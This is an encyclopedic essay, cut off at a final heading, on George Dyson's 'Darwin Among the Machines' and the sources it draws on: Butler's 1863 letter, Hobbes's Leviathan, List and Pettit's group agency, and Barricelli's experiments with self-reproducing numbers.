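# George Dyson's account of undesigned intelligence in computer networks

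## Dyson's 1997 book and its argument

The American writer George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence* (1997) is a history of computing and of ideas about thinking machines. Dyson argues that machine intelligence may appear without anyone designing it. Programs spread across computer networks, people keep and copy the ones that work, and programs combine with other programs. In time the whole network, including its users, may solve problems in ways that none of its parts could carry out or understand. Dyson took his title from a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He also draws on figures ranging from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man in *Leviathan* (1651), to the engineers of the Internet.

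Dyson, born in 1953, grew up on the grounds of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the mathematician John von Neumann and his engineers had recently built one of the first electronic digital computers. His father was the physicist Freeman Dyson, his mother was the logician Verena Huber-Dyson, and his sister Esther published a newsletter for the computer industry. Mateosian (1997) reports in *Darwin among the Machines*, a review for the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, that Dyson left at sixteen to work on boats and live in a tree house nearly a hundred feet above the ground. He never finished high school and became a kayak designer. Jonathan Weber reports in *Evolutionary Idea*, his review for the Los Angeles Times, that Dyson researched the book in a small library in Washington state, by inter-library loan, and interviewed nobody. Dyson called the book "a catalog of beginnings"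 in an interview with the magazine Salon, *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997).

Dyson's subtitle, "The Evolution of Global Intelligence", was a compromise. In a January 2000 speech at Wake Forest University, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, he recalled that his publisher had wanted "The Future of Global Intelligence" because the future sells better than history. Dyson refused, saying he had written a history book. He added that even the final subtitle was the wrong way round, since the book is "more about the global intelligence of evolution". He meant that evolution is itself an intelligent process, and that the closer people come to understanding intelligence, natural or artificial, the more it looks like evolution. Much of the book's argument depends on equating the two.

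### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer when *The Press* of Christchurch printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. He had received a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in 1860 or 1861, according to the chronology of his editor Jones (1912). In the letter he applied the theory to machinery, partly as a joke. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, and predicted that watches might drive clocks to extinction. He described the small lump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, because it had once been a broad foot that kept the heat off the table.

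Butler also wrote that among machines, "subservience to the use of man" plays the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep building and improving useful machines and stop building useless ones. He thought this human selection was faster than natural selection and more prone to error.

Butler thought the comparison between machines and living things held even though machines cannot give birth, because people do that work for them. He wrote that people attend to the "parturition" of machines, as well as feeding and repairing them, and that machines depend on people "for even the continuance of their species". He is inconsistent about how long this will last, saying first that people will always do the work of reproduction and a few lines later that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would like them to. Dyson's argument does not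 require machines to have such organs. If a machine's descendants vary, and people make more of some than of others, a line of machines can change over generations with people as its means of reproduction.

Butler expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, kindly treated and perhaps better off than before. He closed by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if such a war was already impossible, the servitude had already begun. He developed these ideas in "The Book of the Machines", a group of chapters in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and later fell out with Darwin over the role of chance. Lynn Margulis, the biologist who did most to revive the theory that complex cells began as partnerships of simpler ones, reviewed Dyson's book in Times Higher Education, under the title *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998). She describes the quarrel as one between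 luck and cunning. Butler held that living things steer their own evolution by drawing on an accumulated past, which he called memory, and that their tools and machines evolve along with them. Margulis agrees with Butler and notes that Dyson does too.

### The evolutionary terms

Evolution by natural selection needs three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to share their parents' traits (inheritance), and some traits lead their bearers to leave more offspring than others do (selection). None of these conditions requires cells or DNA, so Butler could try applying them to watches and Dyson to computer code.

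Dyson also borrows a distinction from his father, Freeman Dyson, between replication, which makes an exact copy, as of a gene, and reproduction, which makes a similar one, as of an organism. In *Origins of Life* (1985), Freeman Dyson proposed that life may have begun twice, once as simple cells that could feed and divide into rough likenesses of themselves, and once as molecules that could copy themselves exactly but had no metabolism. The molecules may then have infected the cells as parasites and stayed. In the chapter that the online forum Edge published in July 1997, *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, George Dyson applies the idea to computers. The machines, with their power supplies and cycles of operation, correspond to metabolism, and the code corresponds to the replicating molecules. He concedes that the hypothesis "may or may not apply correctly" to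 the first origin of life, so it can hardly count as evidence for a second origin among machines, but it is a reason not to dismiss code merely because it cannot live alone.

An organism's genotype is the set of instructions it inherits, and its phenotype is the body or behaviour those instructions produce. For a program, the stored text is the genotype and what the machine does while running it is the phenotype. People keep a spreadsheet program because of its behaviour, but they copy its text. Biologists call inheritance Lamarckian when parents pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. Animals rarely if ever do this through their genes, but software does it constantly. When a programmer sees a program fail and corrects its text, all later copies inherit the correction. Dyson mentions such "Lamarckian tendencies among machines" but does not develop the idea.

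The last term is host, which means whatever a piece of code needs to run and be copied, whether a machine, a network or a person.

### The argument in five steps

Dyson makes his argument in passages scattered among the history, many of them at the ends of chapters. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Complex things arise when simpler things unite.
2. People and machines copy software, alter it, and keep the versions that work.
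3. Networks let pieces of code combine across many machines.
4. All intelligence is collective, and it resembles the search that evolution carries out.
5. Intelligence may therefore arise at the level of the network, without a designer, and its parts may be unable to comprehend it.

The opening claim rests on symbiogenesis, the origin of a more complex organism by the lasting union of simpler ones that could once reproduce separately. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named the theory in 1909. Dyson compares it to writing, where it is easier to arrive at a sentence by combining words than by combining letters. Fifty random letters, enough for ten five-letter words, have about 10^71 possible sequences (26 to the 50th power), while ten words from a dictionary of 10,000 have 10^40. Starting from words shrinks the search by a factor of more than 10^30, but 10^40 is still far too many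 to search by blind chance, so something has to select promising combinations along the way. In biology the claim is factual and, for some cases, well established. The energy-producing bodies inside animal and plant cells descend from free-living bacteria, and a lichen is a partnership of fungus and alga. Dyson also offers symbiogenesis as the most probable explanation of complex structures in general, "living or otherwise", which is a conjecture. His main support for extending it to computers came from the work of the mathematician Nils Barricelli, who in 1953 filled the memory of the Princeton machine with self-reproducing numbers.

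People copy, modify and discard software, but whether this counts as Darwinian evolution is a question of analogy. Dyson himself raises the objection that humans design programs and that programs do not reproduce on their own. He answers that software corresponds to a molecule of DNA, not to an organism, and that DNA also needs a cell around it to reproduce. He argues that software's dependence on a host therefore "strengthens rather than weakens the analogies with life". This answers the point about reproduction well, but not the point about design. Genetic mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs, whereas programmers usually write a change to meet a need. By Dyson's own figures, IBM's operating system OS/360 took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug. A defender can reply that pigeons evolve under a breeder who knows what he wants, but the breeder only selects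 among variations in the birds, while a programmer also creates the variations.

Much of what Dyson wrote about networks described what could already be observed in 1997. The World Wide Web had been public for about six years. The Internet beneath it works by packet switching, which splits a message into small blocks that can take different routes through the network, and Dyson called the protocols for this "a particularly virulent strain of symbiotic code". Code that had once travelled on floppy disks could now reach millions of machines almost at once. Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems had released in 1995, let one program run on many different kinds of computer. The hardware was growing too, and in his Wake Forest speech Dyson put world output at around 500 million chips a day and cited a Bell Labs estimate of 50,000 miles of new optical fibre a day. He was drawing an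 analogy when he compared a program running on many machines to a genotype at work in each cell of a body. He was making a forecast, despite his dislike of forecasts, when he wrote that mobile pieces of code "will form higher-level structures distributed across the net".

Dyson's boldest claim in the book is that "all intelligence is collective". In a passage quoted in *review darwin among the machines* (Sasaki, 2009), he goes on to say that intelligence arises in the same way among a billion neurons, a billion microprocessors or a billion molecules in a cell, by "the accumulation of random bits of wisdom through the power of small mistakes". A brain does consist of neurons that are not individually intelligent. The rest of the claim follows from Dyson's definition of intelligence as efficient search, the ability to pick what works out of a great many possibilities. By that definition, a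 species that adapts is intelligent, and so is a market. A reader who thinks intelligence also requires understanding, purposes or a point of view will conclude that evolution resembles thought but is not the same thing.

Dyson's conclusion is an inference, and he words it as a possibility. Even if every intelligence is a collective, not every collective need be intelligent, and a network might carry any amount of traffic without thinking. "Undesigned" refers to the network as a whole. People design its parts, but Dyson doubts that anyone planned how they would all fit together. Paul Baran, one of the inventors of packet switching, compared technology to a cathedral on which each newcomer lays a block and then claims to have built the whole. Dyson returns to the neuron, which cannot understand what the brain is thinking, to argue that people might not comprehend such an intelligence. In a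 passage from *Darwin Among the Machines* that Cohen (1998) quotes, he calls it "presumptuous to assume" that artificial intelligence will work on a level or a time scale that people can grasp. The comparison is suggestive, but people, unlike neurons, can study the system they belong to.

### Other writers on machine succession

Several writers of the period expected something to succeed humanity as it then was. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected robots to inherit the earth as the offspring of human minds, in bodies of their own. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Out of Control* (1994) that the line between machines and organisms was fading, as James reports in *Anthills of the interface*, and used the beehive as his model of an intelligence made of many simple members. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) described humanity and its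 technology as a single superorganism, with people as its cells and libraries as its memory. Dyson differs most from Moravec, because the successor he describes includes the people who use the network rather than being a separate machine. He told Salon that the Net would stop working within a minute without the people at their desks. His view is closer to Kelly's and closest to Stock's, though Stock thought the merger beneficial and Dyson was less sure. In the same interview, Dyson said that the arrival of multicellular life "was the end of freedom" for single-celled organisms, and he thought people had reached a similar stage.

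### Reception

Reviewers liked the history better than the thesis. Baran, who appears in the book, praised its historical accuracy in a review that Ware (1997), his colleague at the RAND Corporation, passed on to a mailing list in an e-mail titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Baran's praise is good testimony on the origins of packet switching but has little bearing on whether networks can think. In the Los Angeles Times, Weber admired an "original, creative work of intellectual history" but found the pages on symbiogenesis often impenetrable, and he suspected that whether readers accepted the thesis would depend as much on their temperament as on the evidence. Hilary Burton of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory wrote that Darwinian evolution among machines "remains unproved" in a notice for *Library Journal*, reprinted on Bookmate's page for *Darwin Among the Machines*. The philosopher Peter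 Suber, in his *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, called the thesis fascinating but short of detail.

Cohen and Mateosian disagreed about the book's thesis. Cohen took Dyson to be claiming that a conscious mind will inevitably evolve from present technology. Mateosian wrote that "Dyson makes no predictions" and wondered whether the book had an identifiable thesis at all. Dyson's own wording is closer to Mateosian's reading. He wrote that it was too early to expect a meaningful answer about what mind, if any, would emerge.

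The sharpest review, the "Hypewatch" column in The Independent's *Books* (1998), called the book "technological history with a mystical spin". The columnist complained that Dyson had made a history shaped by politics and money look like a force of nature, which would please the software companies. This is a serious objection to an argument about selection, because companies and governments decided which machines to fund and which programs to sell. An account that attributes all those decisions to "the environment" leaves out the people who made them.

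## Hobbes's Leviathan as a model of a collective artificial agent

Dyson opens his history with Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which argues that people can live in peace only under a single authority that all of them have accepted. Hobbes wrote it in Paris, where he had fled before the English Civil War. He based his political theory on a mechanical account of life and thought, which interested Dyson more than the politics. Hobbes gives this account in the introduction and chapter 5. In chapters 16 and 17, which cover the politics, he explains how a crowd of separate people can act as one. Dyson has to explain how a network can do the same.

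### The artificial man

In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes life as "but a motion of limbs" that begins in some main part inside the body. He therefore asks why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as having "an artificial life". The heart, he writes, is only a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. He then moves from artificial animals to the state, which he calls "but an artificial man" and names after Leviathan, the sea monster in the Book of Job.

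Hobbes then compares the parts of the state to those of a person. Sovereignty is the soul, magistrates are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, counsellors are the memory, and the laws are the state's "artificial reason and will". Civil war is its death. He compares the covenants by which people first joined together to God's words in Genesis, "Let us make man", and adds that man is both the material of the state and its maker.

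### Reasoning as reckoning

In chapter 5 Hobbes defines reason as "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting. People can reckon with more than numbers. A logician adds two names to make a statement, as when "man" and "living creature" give "man is a living creature". He adds two statements to make a syllogism, and several syllogisms to make a proof. A lawyer adds laws to facts to find out who is in the right.

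If reasoning is a sequence of simple operations on symbols, something other than a human mind might carry it out. Hobbes did not describe what that might be, or how a reasoner chooses which names to add. In his short history *Machine Intelligence*, Phil Husbands, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, credits *Leviathan* with a combinatorial theory of thinking but calls its account of possible mechanisms "very sketchy". Dyson went further in his Wake Forest speech, saying that Hobbes was the first to make explicit how all the processes of thought could be built up from binary arithmetic. Hobbes had no binary arithmetic, which Leibniz worked out a generation later. The long passage on computation that Dyson read to his audience comes from *De Corpore* (1655), where Hobbes restated the doctrine, not from *Leviathan*.

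In Chapter 5, Hobbes also discusses what happens when several people reckon and get different answers. He thought that nature supplies no standard of correct reasoning they can appeal to. They must agree to accept the ruling of an arbitrator or judge as final, or they will come to blows or never settle the matter.

### How a multitude becomes one person

Hobbes explains in chapter 16 how one person can act for another. He calls whoever speaks or acts the "actor" and whoever owns those words and actions the "author". A contract that the actor makes within his authority binds the author. A multitude becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the consent of every member. Hobbes says that "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" makes the person one, so the members can go on disagreeing with one another.

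Hobbes says that a bridge or a hospital can have a representative, such as an overseer, but cannot be an author, because a lifeless thing cannot authorise anybody to act for it. By this rule, a machine could not be a party to the agreement that founds the commonwealth.

In that agreement, described in chapter 17, each person promises every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. From then on, everything the sovereign does counts as the subjects' own act. Hobbes also considers bees and ants, which live together without a government while each follows its own appetite and judgement. He says their agreement is natural, whereas agreement among people is artificial and does not last without a common power to enforce it.

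### Dyson's reading

Dyson treats Leviathan as an early theory of a collective mind. He told the Wake Forest audience that Hobbes had proposed that society was "a collective organism that had a life of its own". In *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a 2009 essay for the magazine Make, he wrote that Hobbes expected the commonwealth to "coalesce" into Leviathan, which would draw its substance from the commonwealth's institutions and "the ingenuity of its machines". The result would be an artificial intelligence ranking between humankind and God. In Mateosian's description of the same reading, hearts, nerves and muscles give rise to a person, whose life and thought are of a higher order than theirs, and people, institutions and machines give rise to a group intelligence of a still higher order.

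Some of this is in Hobbes, who gives the state a memory, a reason and a will. In chapter 26 he writes that law comes from the reason of "this our artificial man the Commonwealth" and not from the wisdom of individual judges. But Dyson added the machines. Hobbes uses watches to show that an artificial thing can have a kind of life, but he does not include them among the parts of the state. He also says that people make the state by covenant, for their own protection, not that it will coalesce.

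The larger difficulty is that Dyson's network has neither a covenant nor a sovereign. In the chapter on Edge, Dyson describes software producers writing, copying, borrowing and stealing code, with useful code outliving the companies that made it. Nobody in this description authorises anyone to act for the whole. The network resembles the beehive much more than the commonwealth, and Hobbes used the beehive to argue that people could not live that way. Mateosian thought that Hobbes lacked only a mechanism of evolution to have a coherent modern position. But evolution would replace the covenant, and so remove Hobbes's reason for treating the state as one person.

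Dyson could reply that real states did not begin with a covenant either. Hobbes partly concedes this, since he accepts that a state can begin in conquest, when the defeated promise obedience out of fear, and admits in his conclusion that hardly any state had beginnings that could be justified in conscience. A state that grew out of wars and accidents can still make treaties and keep them. The lack of a founder therefore does not defeat the analogy, though it does leave the network without a known author.

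The Internet's lack of a representative is a more serious problem. A state can declare war because certain people and procedures can decide on its behalf. The Internet has standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes its technical protocols, but they cannot commit the network to a course of action. The analogy still supports the idea that a whole can act through its parts, even if the whole is artificial, but it fails to account for decisions, because no part of the network can decide for the whole.

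### When a group counts as an agent

A group may not need a sovereign in order to decide. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argued that some organised groups are agents in their own right, and they set out conditions that a court or a company can meet without a ruler. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the conditions. An agent has:

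- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List gives the example of a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it. The conditions apply regardless of how the agent came to exist or what it consists of, but they exclude many groups. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because attributing a shared belief or goal to them would not better explain their movements. Even workers who strike together need not form an agent, since what each worker wants may fully explain the strike. List argues that social scientists need to refer to the beliefs and goals of firms and states themselves, which is a provisional reason to think these groups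 really have them.

The beliefs of a group need not match those of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. They agree that he is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q), and they settle each question by majority vote.

| | p: valid contract | q: he broke it | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
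| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge is consistent, the court contradicts itself by affirming that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, while denying that both are true. Hobbes wrote in chapter 16 that when an assembly represents the people, the voice of the majority must count as the voice of all. He preferred a monarch, who cannot disagree with himself out of envy or self-interest as an assembly can. The example of the court shows that an assembly can contradict itself even when its members are honest and free of envy.

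Changing the size of the majority does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that for connected questions like these, no voting procedure can have all four of these properties: it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives all members equal weight, decides each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always produces complete and consistent answers. To be consistent, a group must give up one of them. The court could vote only on p and q and derive the verdict from the results. The defendant would then be liable, although two of the three judges think he is not.

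Adding a third requirement, r, can widen the gap between the court's view and its judges' views. If each judge rejects a different one of p, q and r, each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the court concludes that all three hold, which every judge denies. List takes such cases as evidence that a group's view on a question is not a simple function of its members' views on that question. This helps Dyson's account because it shows how a whole can reach a conclusion that none of its parts reaches.

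Critics doubt that the result requires a separate group agent. If the court votes on p and q and derives the verdict, Judge B can see that the defendant will lose. Although he believes p, he can vote against it, defeating it by two votes to one and getting the verdict he wants. B's tactics then explain the outcome, not the court's beliefs. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) object to an earlier step in the argument, denying that List and Pettit's formal requirements can naturally be read as descriptions of how groups behave. Their objection does not affect the arithmetic of the voting example, but it casts doubt on how often real groups work as the theorem assumes.

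Even if List and Pettit are right, Dyson's network does not clearly qualify as an agent. Some of its parts minimally meet the conditions. A routing system, for example, records which links are working and uses that record to deliver messages. But nothing makes the contents of the network as a whole consistent, and it can store two contradictory documents indefinitely. Engineers can predict its traffic from its protocols and demand without attributing beliefs to it, much as forecasters predict the weather. List cites the atmosphere as a system that people understand better through physical causes than through goals. A network might still solve problems well enough to count as intelligent even if it is not an agent, but establishing that would require measuring its performance.

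### States, firms and AI

List comes closest to Dyson when he suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one whose hardware is social instead of electronic. The same kind of agency could run on neurons, circuits or people following rules, and he expects technology to blur the boundaries between them. He also supports Dyson against Hobbes by accepting that an agent might have no designer, since programs that evolve in an artificial environment could become agents although nobody designed or operates them.

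List notes that people make up a group but only cause an AI system to exist. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to his paper, gives this difference more weight. It argues that some members of a company have a special responsibility for it because of their place in its structure, and that nobody stands in that relation to an AI system. It adds that some programs that keep learning after their release have nobody who controls them as a board controls a company. Dyson's network falls between the two cases. Its users are parts of it, as citizens are parts of a state, but sending an e-mail does not authorise anything the network does, so there may be nobody to hold accountable.

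The political theorist David Runciman also starts from Hobbes in *The Handover* (2023), but he reaches a more political conclusion than Dyson. According to Blake Smith in Literary Review, Runciman holds that two "artificial intelligences", the state and the corporation, have dominated the last few centuries and will be the best means of restraining AI. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as calling states and corporations "both like and unlike AIs". He also says that human beings "are the source of [the state's] ability to function", which the Kirkus reviewer finds reassuring.

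Dyson said much the same of the Net. But Runciman's artificial agents have governments, boards and courts, so people know where to direct a vote or a lawsuit. He can therefore recommend, according to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), that societies make the checks they have placed on governments and firms work for AI as well. In Dyson's network, people can direct votes and lawsuits only at the firms and states that run parts of it.

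Relying on the state brings back Hobbes's own problem: an authority strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to harm them. In *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, a review for the New Statesman, Eagleton (2023) complains that Runciman doesn't question the supremacy of the state and ignores its inequities.

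## Barricelli's experiments with self-reproducing numbers

Dyson's main evidence that symbiogenesis can happen inside a computer came from the work of Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), an Italian-Norwegian mathematician who also studied the genetics of viruses. In his Princeton experiments of 1953 to 1956, numbers reproduced in the computer's memory according to fixed rules. He wanted to see whether they would join into larger self-reproducing patterns and whether those patterns would then evolve, and both happened. But he had chosen rules under which no number could reproduce alone, which limits what the results can prove.

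### Symbiogenesis in biology

Merezhkovsky believed that plant and animal cells descend from two kinds of living matter, the material of bacteria, fungi and blue-green algae and an amoeba-like material without a nucleus. He supposed that amoeba-like creatures ate the microbes, some of which survived inside them and became nuclei. In the chapter on Edge, Dyson finds it natural that Russian botanists led this research, since lichens sustained life in their barren north. Boris Kozo-Polyansky extended the theory in 1924. Outside Russia most biologists ignored or rejected it, and the American cell biologist Edmund Wilson called it "an entertaining fantasy".

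Margulis, who revived the theory in the late 1960s, traced two structures inside cells to free-living bacteria: mitochondria, which release energy from food, and chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Both have their own DNA, separate from that in the nucleus, and both multiply by dividing, as bacteria do. When biologists learned to read gene sequences, they found that mitochondrial genes resemble those of one group of bacteria and chloroplast genes those of another. Biologists now accept that both structures came from bacteria. Merezhkovsky's account of the nucleus is less widely accepted, and biologists still dispute where the nucleus came from.

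Margulis went further in *Acquiring Genomes* (2002), written with her son Dorion Sagan, and argued that symbiosis is the main source of new species. Most biologists reject this claim. They generally think a species splits when two populations stop interbreeding, often because geography separates them, and different mutations build up in each until they can no longer interbreed. Permanent mergers between distant forms of life are rare by comparison, though a few had enormous consequences. The accepted cases therefore lend little support to Dyson's conjecture that union best explains complex structures in general.

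### Barricelli's case for uniting genes

Barricelli applied symbiogenesis to genes themselves. He proposed that they had once been independent, virus-like organisms, and that the first cells formed when such organisms united. Barricelli (1962) reached this view in *Numerical testing of evolution theories* by arguing that a theory of evolution must start with the simplest things that copy themselves and mutate. It cannot start with an amoeba, because an amoeba's complexity is part of what the theory has to explain. But a single gene usually has only two known forms, so selection can only pick the better one.

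If n genes with two forms each unite, they can form 2^n different organisms, which is more than a million for 20 genes. Barricelli had several thousand genes in mind, and thought it no longer fantastic that some combination of them might correspond to a fruit fly or a human being.

Barricelli illustrated the problem with numbers that could reproduce on their own. Each number left one copy in its own column and another at a distance equal to its value, and numbers that collided produced new ones by addition and subtraction. Some numbers lasted longer than others, so selection occurred. But he wrote that such numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

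Barricelli turned to bacteria for biological support. The K12 strain of *Escherichia coli* carries viruses lodged in its genetic material, and some of these can carry bacterial genes to another bacterium. He thought that sexual reproduction began this way, with genes moving from host to host like parasites, and that evolution later made the exchange more orderly.

His argument has two weaknesses. First, genomes can also grow without separate organisms uniting, when a cell mistakenly copies a gene twice and the two copies then mutate differently. Biologists regard such duplications as a major source of new genes. Second, the figure 2^n includes useless combinations, so it has the same problem as Dyson's comparison to words and sentences.

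### The world of numbers and its norms

Barricelli ran his experiments in a ring of 512 cells. Each cell held 8 bits, enough to store one number or mark the cell as empty. The ring took up 4,096 bits, a tenth of the machine's memory. Operating systems and programming languages did not yet exist, and Barricelli wrote his instructions in binary code. Dyson, in *Barricelli's Universe*, dates the first run to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, when Barricelli seeded the ring with random numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. The numbers ran from −18 to 18, according to the media scholar Galloway.

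Barricelli described this first series in a 1954 Italian paper in the journal *Methodos*, since translated into English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). Its translators, Taylor and Bianchi, believe it to be the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life (*A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, 2026). They add that the paper remained obscure, and that it would have made Barricelli a founder of the field of artificial life if researchers had known of it in the 1980s.

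Barricelli called each number a gene, each update of the ring a generation, and each rule a norm. The 1962 paper gives the copying norm as follows:

1. A number n moves n cells to the right in the next generation if it is positive, and the same distance to the left if it is negative. It leaves no copy in its old place.
2. If a different number, m, currently occupies the cell where n is going to land, a second n appears in the next generation. It lies m cells from the place where n started, to the right if m is positive and to the left if m is negative.
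3. If another different number occupies that second cell, the step repeats with the value of that number, so a single n can leave three or more copies.

Another norm determines what happens when two numbers arrive in the same cell. In its simplest form, the cell becomes empty if the numbers differ and keeps one copy if they are the same. This form allows no mutation, because no new number can appear.

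To get mutations, Barricelli changed the treatment of collisions between different numbers. Under one version, which he called Rule A, the cell where the numbers collide is left empty, as before, if it was occupied in the previous generation. If the cell was empty, a new number appears there. The new number's size is the distance between the nearest number to the left and the nearest to the right in the previous generation. It is positive if those two neighbours have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. If there is no neighbour on one side, which can happen only in a world with edges, the cell stays empty.

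Mutation under Rule A involves no chance, so once Barricelli had seeded the ring, each generation determined the next. In earlier runs he had also tried mutations based on random numbers, and he reported comparable results.

### A pair of numbers worked by hand

A 1 by itself moves one cell to the right in every generation and never multiplies. A 1 with a −1 immediately to its right behaves quite differently, as the first few generations show:

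| Generation | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 1 | −1 | | | |
| 1 | | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | | |
| 2 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In generation 0 the 1 is in cell 4, so it moves to cell 5. Because cell 5 holds a different number, −1, a second 1 appears in cell 3, one cell to the left of where the first began. The −1 moves from cell 5 to cell 4. Because cell 4 holds a 1, a second −1 appears in cell 6, one cell to the right of where the first began, bringing the total to four numbers.

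In the next step, two 1s arrive in cell 4 and two −1s arrive in cell 5. Because the two numbers arriving in each cell are identical, one of them survives there, and the pattern grows to six cells instead of eight. From then on it gains one cell at each end in every generation. If nothing blocked it, it would fill Barricelli's ring of 512 cells in 255 generations.

These double arrivals also allow the pattern to repair itself. If someone erases the 1 in cell 5 of generation 1, the row becomes 1, −1, an empty cell and −1. Applying the norm to this damaged row gives 1, −1, 1, −1 in cells 2 to 5. This closes the gap, but the pattern grows less than it would have without the damage.

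A collision occurs if a 2 stands three cells to the left of a −1 with nothing between them, because both land in the same empty cell. Under the first collision norm, both numbers disappear. Under Rule A, they leave a −3 because they stood three cells apart and had opposite signs.

### Patterns that reproduced, crossed and repaired themselves

With larger numbers the patterns become more elaborate. In one of Barricelli's examples, the numbers 5, 1 and −3 formed, within a few generations, a repeating block of eight cells: 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. Applying the norm to a row full of such blocks gives the same row, shifted five cells to the right. Barricelli called such a pattern a symbioorganism, his word for a self-reproducing structure made of several self-reproducing parts that depend on one another.

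Barricelli tested how easily symbioorganisms form by using coin tosses to set the starting contents of a row of 80 cells. Two heads gave a 1, two tails gave a −1, and one of each left the cell empty. Over about a hundred generations under Rule A, other numbers arose by mutation and several different symbioorganisms formed, including the pair 1, −1. He concluded that their formation is not rare if no established symbioorganism is in the way.

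Some symbioorganisms could cross, exchanging genes to produce offspring with a mixture of both parents' genes. Barricelli placed the pattern 9, −11, 1, −7 to the left of 5, −11, 1, −3. Where they met, 5, −11, 1, −7 appeared, combining the 5 from one parent with the −7 from the other. When he reversed the order, he got the other mixture, 9, −11, 1, −3, and crossing the two mixtures could give back the original parents. He had written no norm for crossing, which resulted from the copying norm when two similar patterns overlapped. He noted that many pairs crossed less neatly.

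He also tested self-repair by removing a large share of the numbers, chosen at random, from about five neighbouring copies of a symbioorganism. Together the copies restored the original pattern within a few generations, though none could have recovered alone. Repair was more likely to succeed when more neighbours took part, and some patterns survived with genes missing. In the worked example, neighbours help because each number in the middle of a pattern can come from more than one parent.

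The coin-toss experiment also produced a parasite. Alone, the pattern (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, empty) lost its numbers one by one until none remained. Beside the pair (1, −1), it reproduced normally while the pair gradually disappeared. Barricelli thought parasites were one of the main difficulties in his experiments, because they often destroyed their hosts and then died out.

Barricelli warned readers not to conclude from these biological names that the numbers were alive. His 1962 paper opens with a note that they "are not living, not in the sense commonly attributed to this term". He asked readers to treat words such as "organism" and "mutation" as mathematical terms, chosen because they were easy to remember. But at the end of the paper he also refused to call the numbers models of life. He regarded them as a class of self-reproducing structures in their own right, and thought it made more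 sense to ask whether living things are symbioorganisms than whether symbioorganisms are living. In Cabinet's *Creative Evolution*, Galloway writes that in Barricelli's mind the numbers were "true organisms", which leaves out the warning.

### Takeover by a single variety

Evolution soon stopped in the large Princeton runs. Within a few hundred generations, a single primitive symbioorganism had spread around the whole ring, a state Barricelli called "organized homogeneity". Numbers that arrived in the same cell were then identical, so there were no collisions between different numbers and no mutations.

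Changing the mutation rule usually led to a different winner. Sometimes it led to "disorganized homogeneity", in which no pattern survived and any new one soon broke up. Barricelli suspected that a parasite had used up its last hosts and then starved, but he admitted he did not entirely understand the cause.

Barricelli found three remedies. The first dealt with parasites, especially those consisting of a single gene. The copying norm let a number leave several copies in one generation if it kept landing under different numbers, and simple parasites had multiplied this way quickly enough to overwhelm more complex patterns. Dyson writes that after the first runs of 1953, Barricelli modified the norm so that parasites could reproduce only once per generation. Barricelli reported that without this advantage, a dangerous one-gene parasite might become harmless, or even a useful part of a larger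 organism.

Barricelli's second remedy was to make the world less uniform by using different mutation rules in different parts of the ring, so that a pattern that did well in one region might fail in the next. In the run he described most fully, four regions had four different rules. His third remedy was to run several worlds in parallel, with slightly different copying norms, and to exchange blocks of 50 to 100 consecutive numbers between two of them every 200 or 500 generations. If one pattern had taken over a world, the imported numbers caused new collisions there.

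With these methods Barricelli kept evolution going for several thousand generations. He called his aim "unlimited evolution", and Taylor, Dorin and Korb note that researchers now usually call it open-ended evolution. His runs of 5,000 generations are too short to show that the evolution had no limit, and the longest-lived line was changing more slowly well before the end.

### The run of 1956

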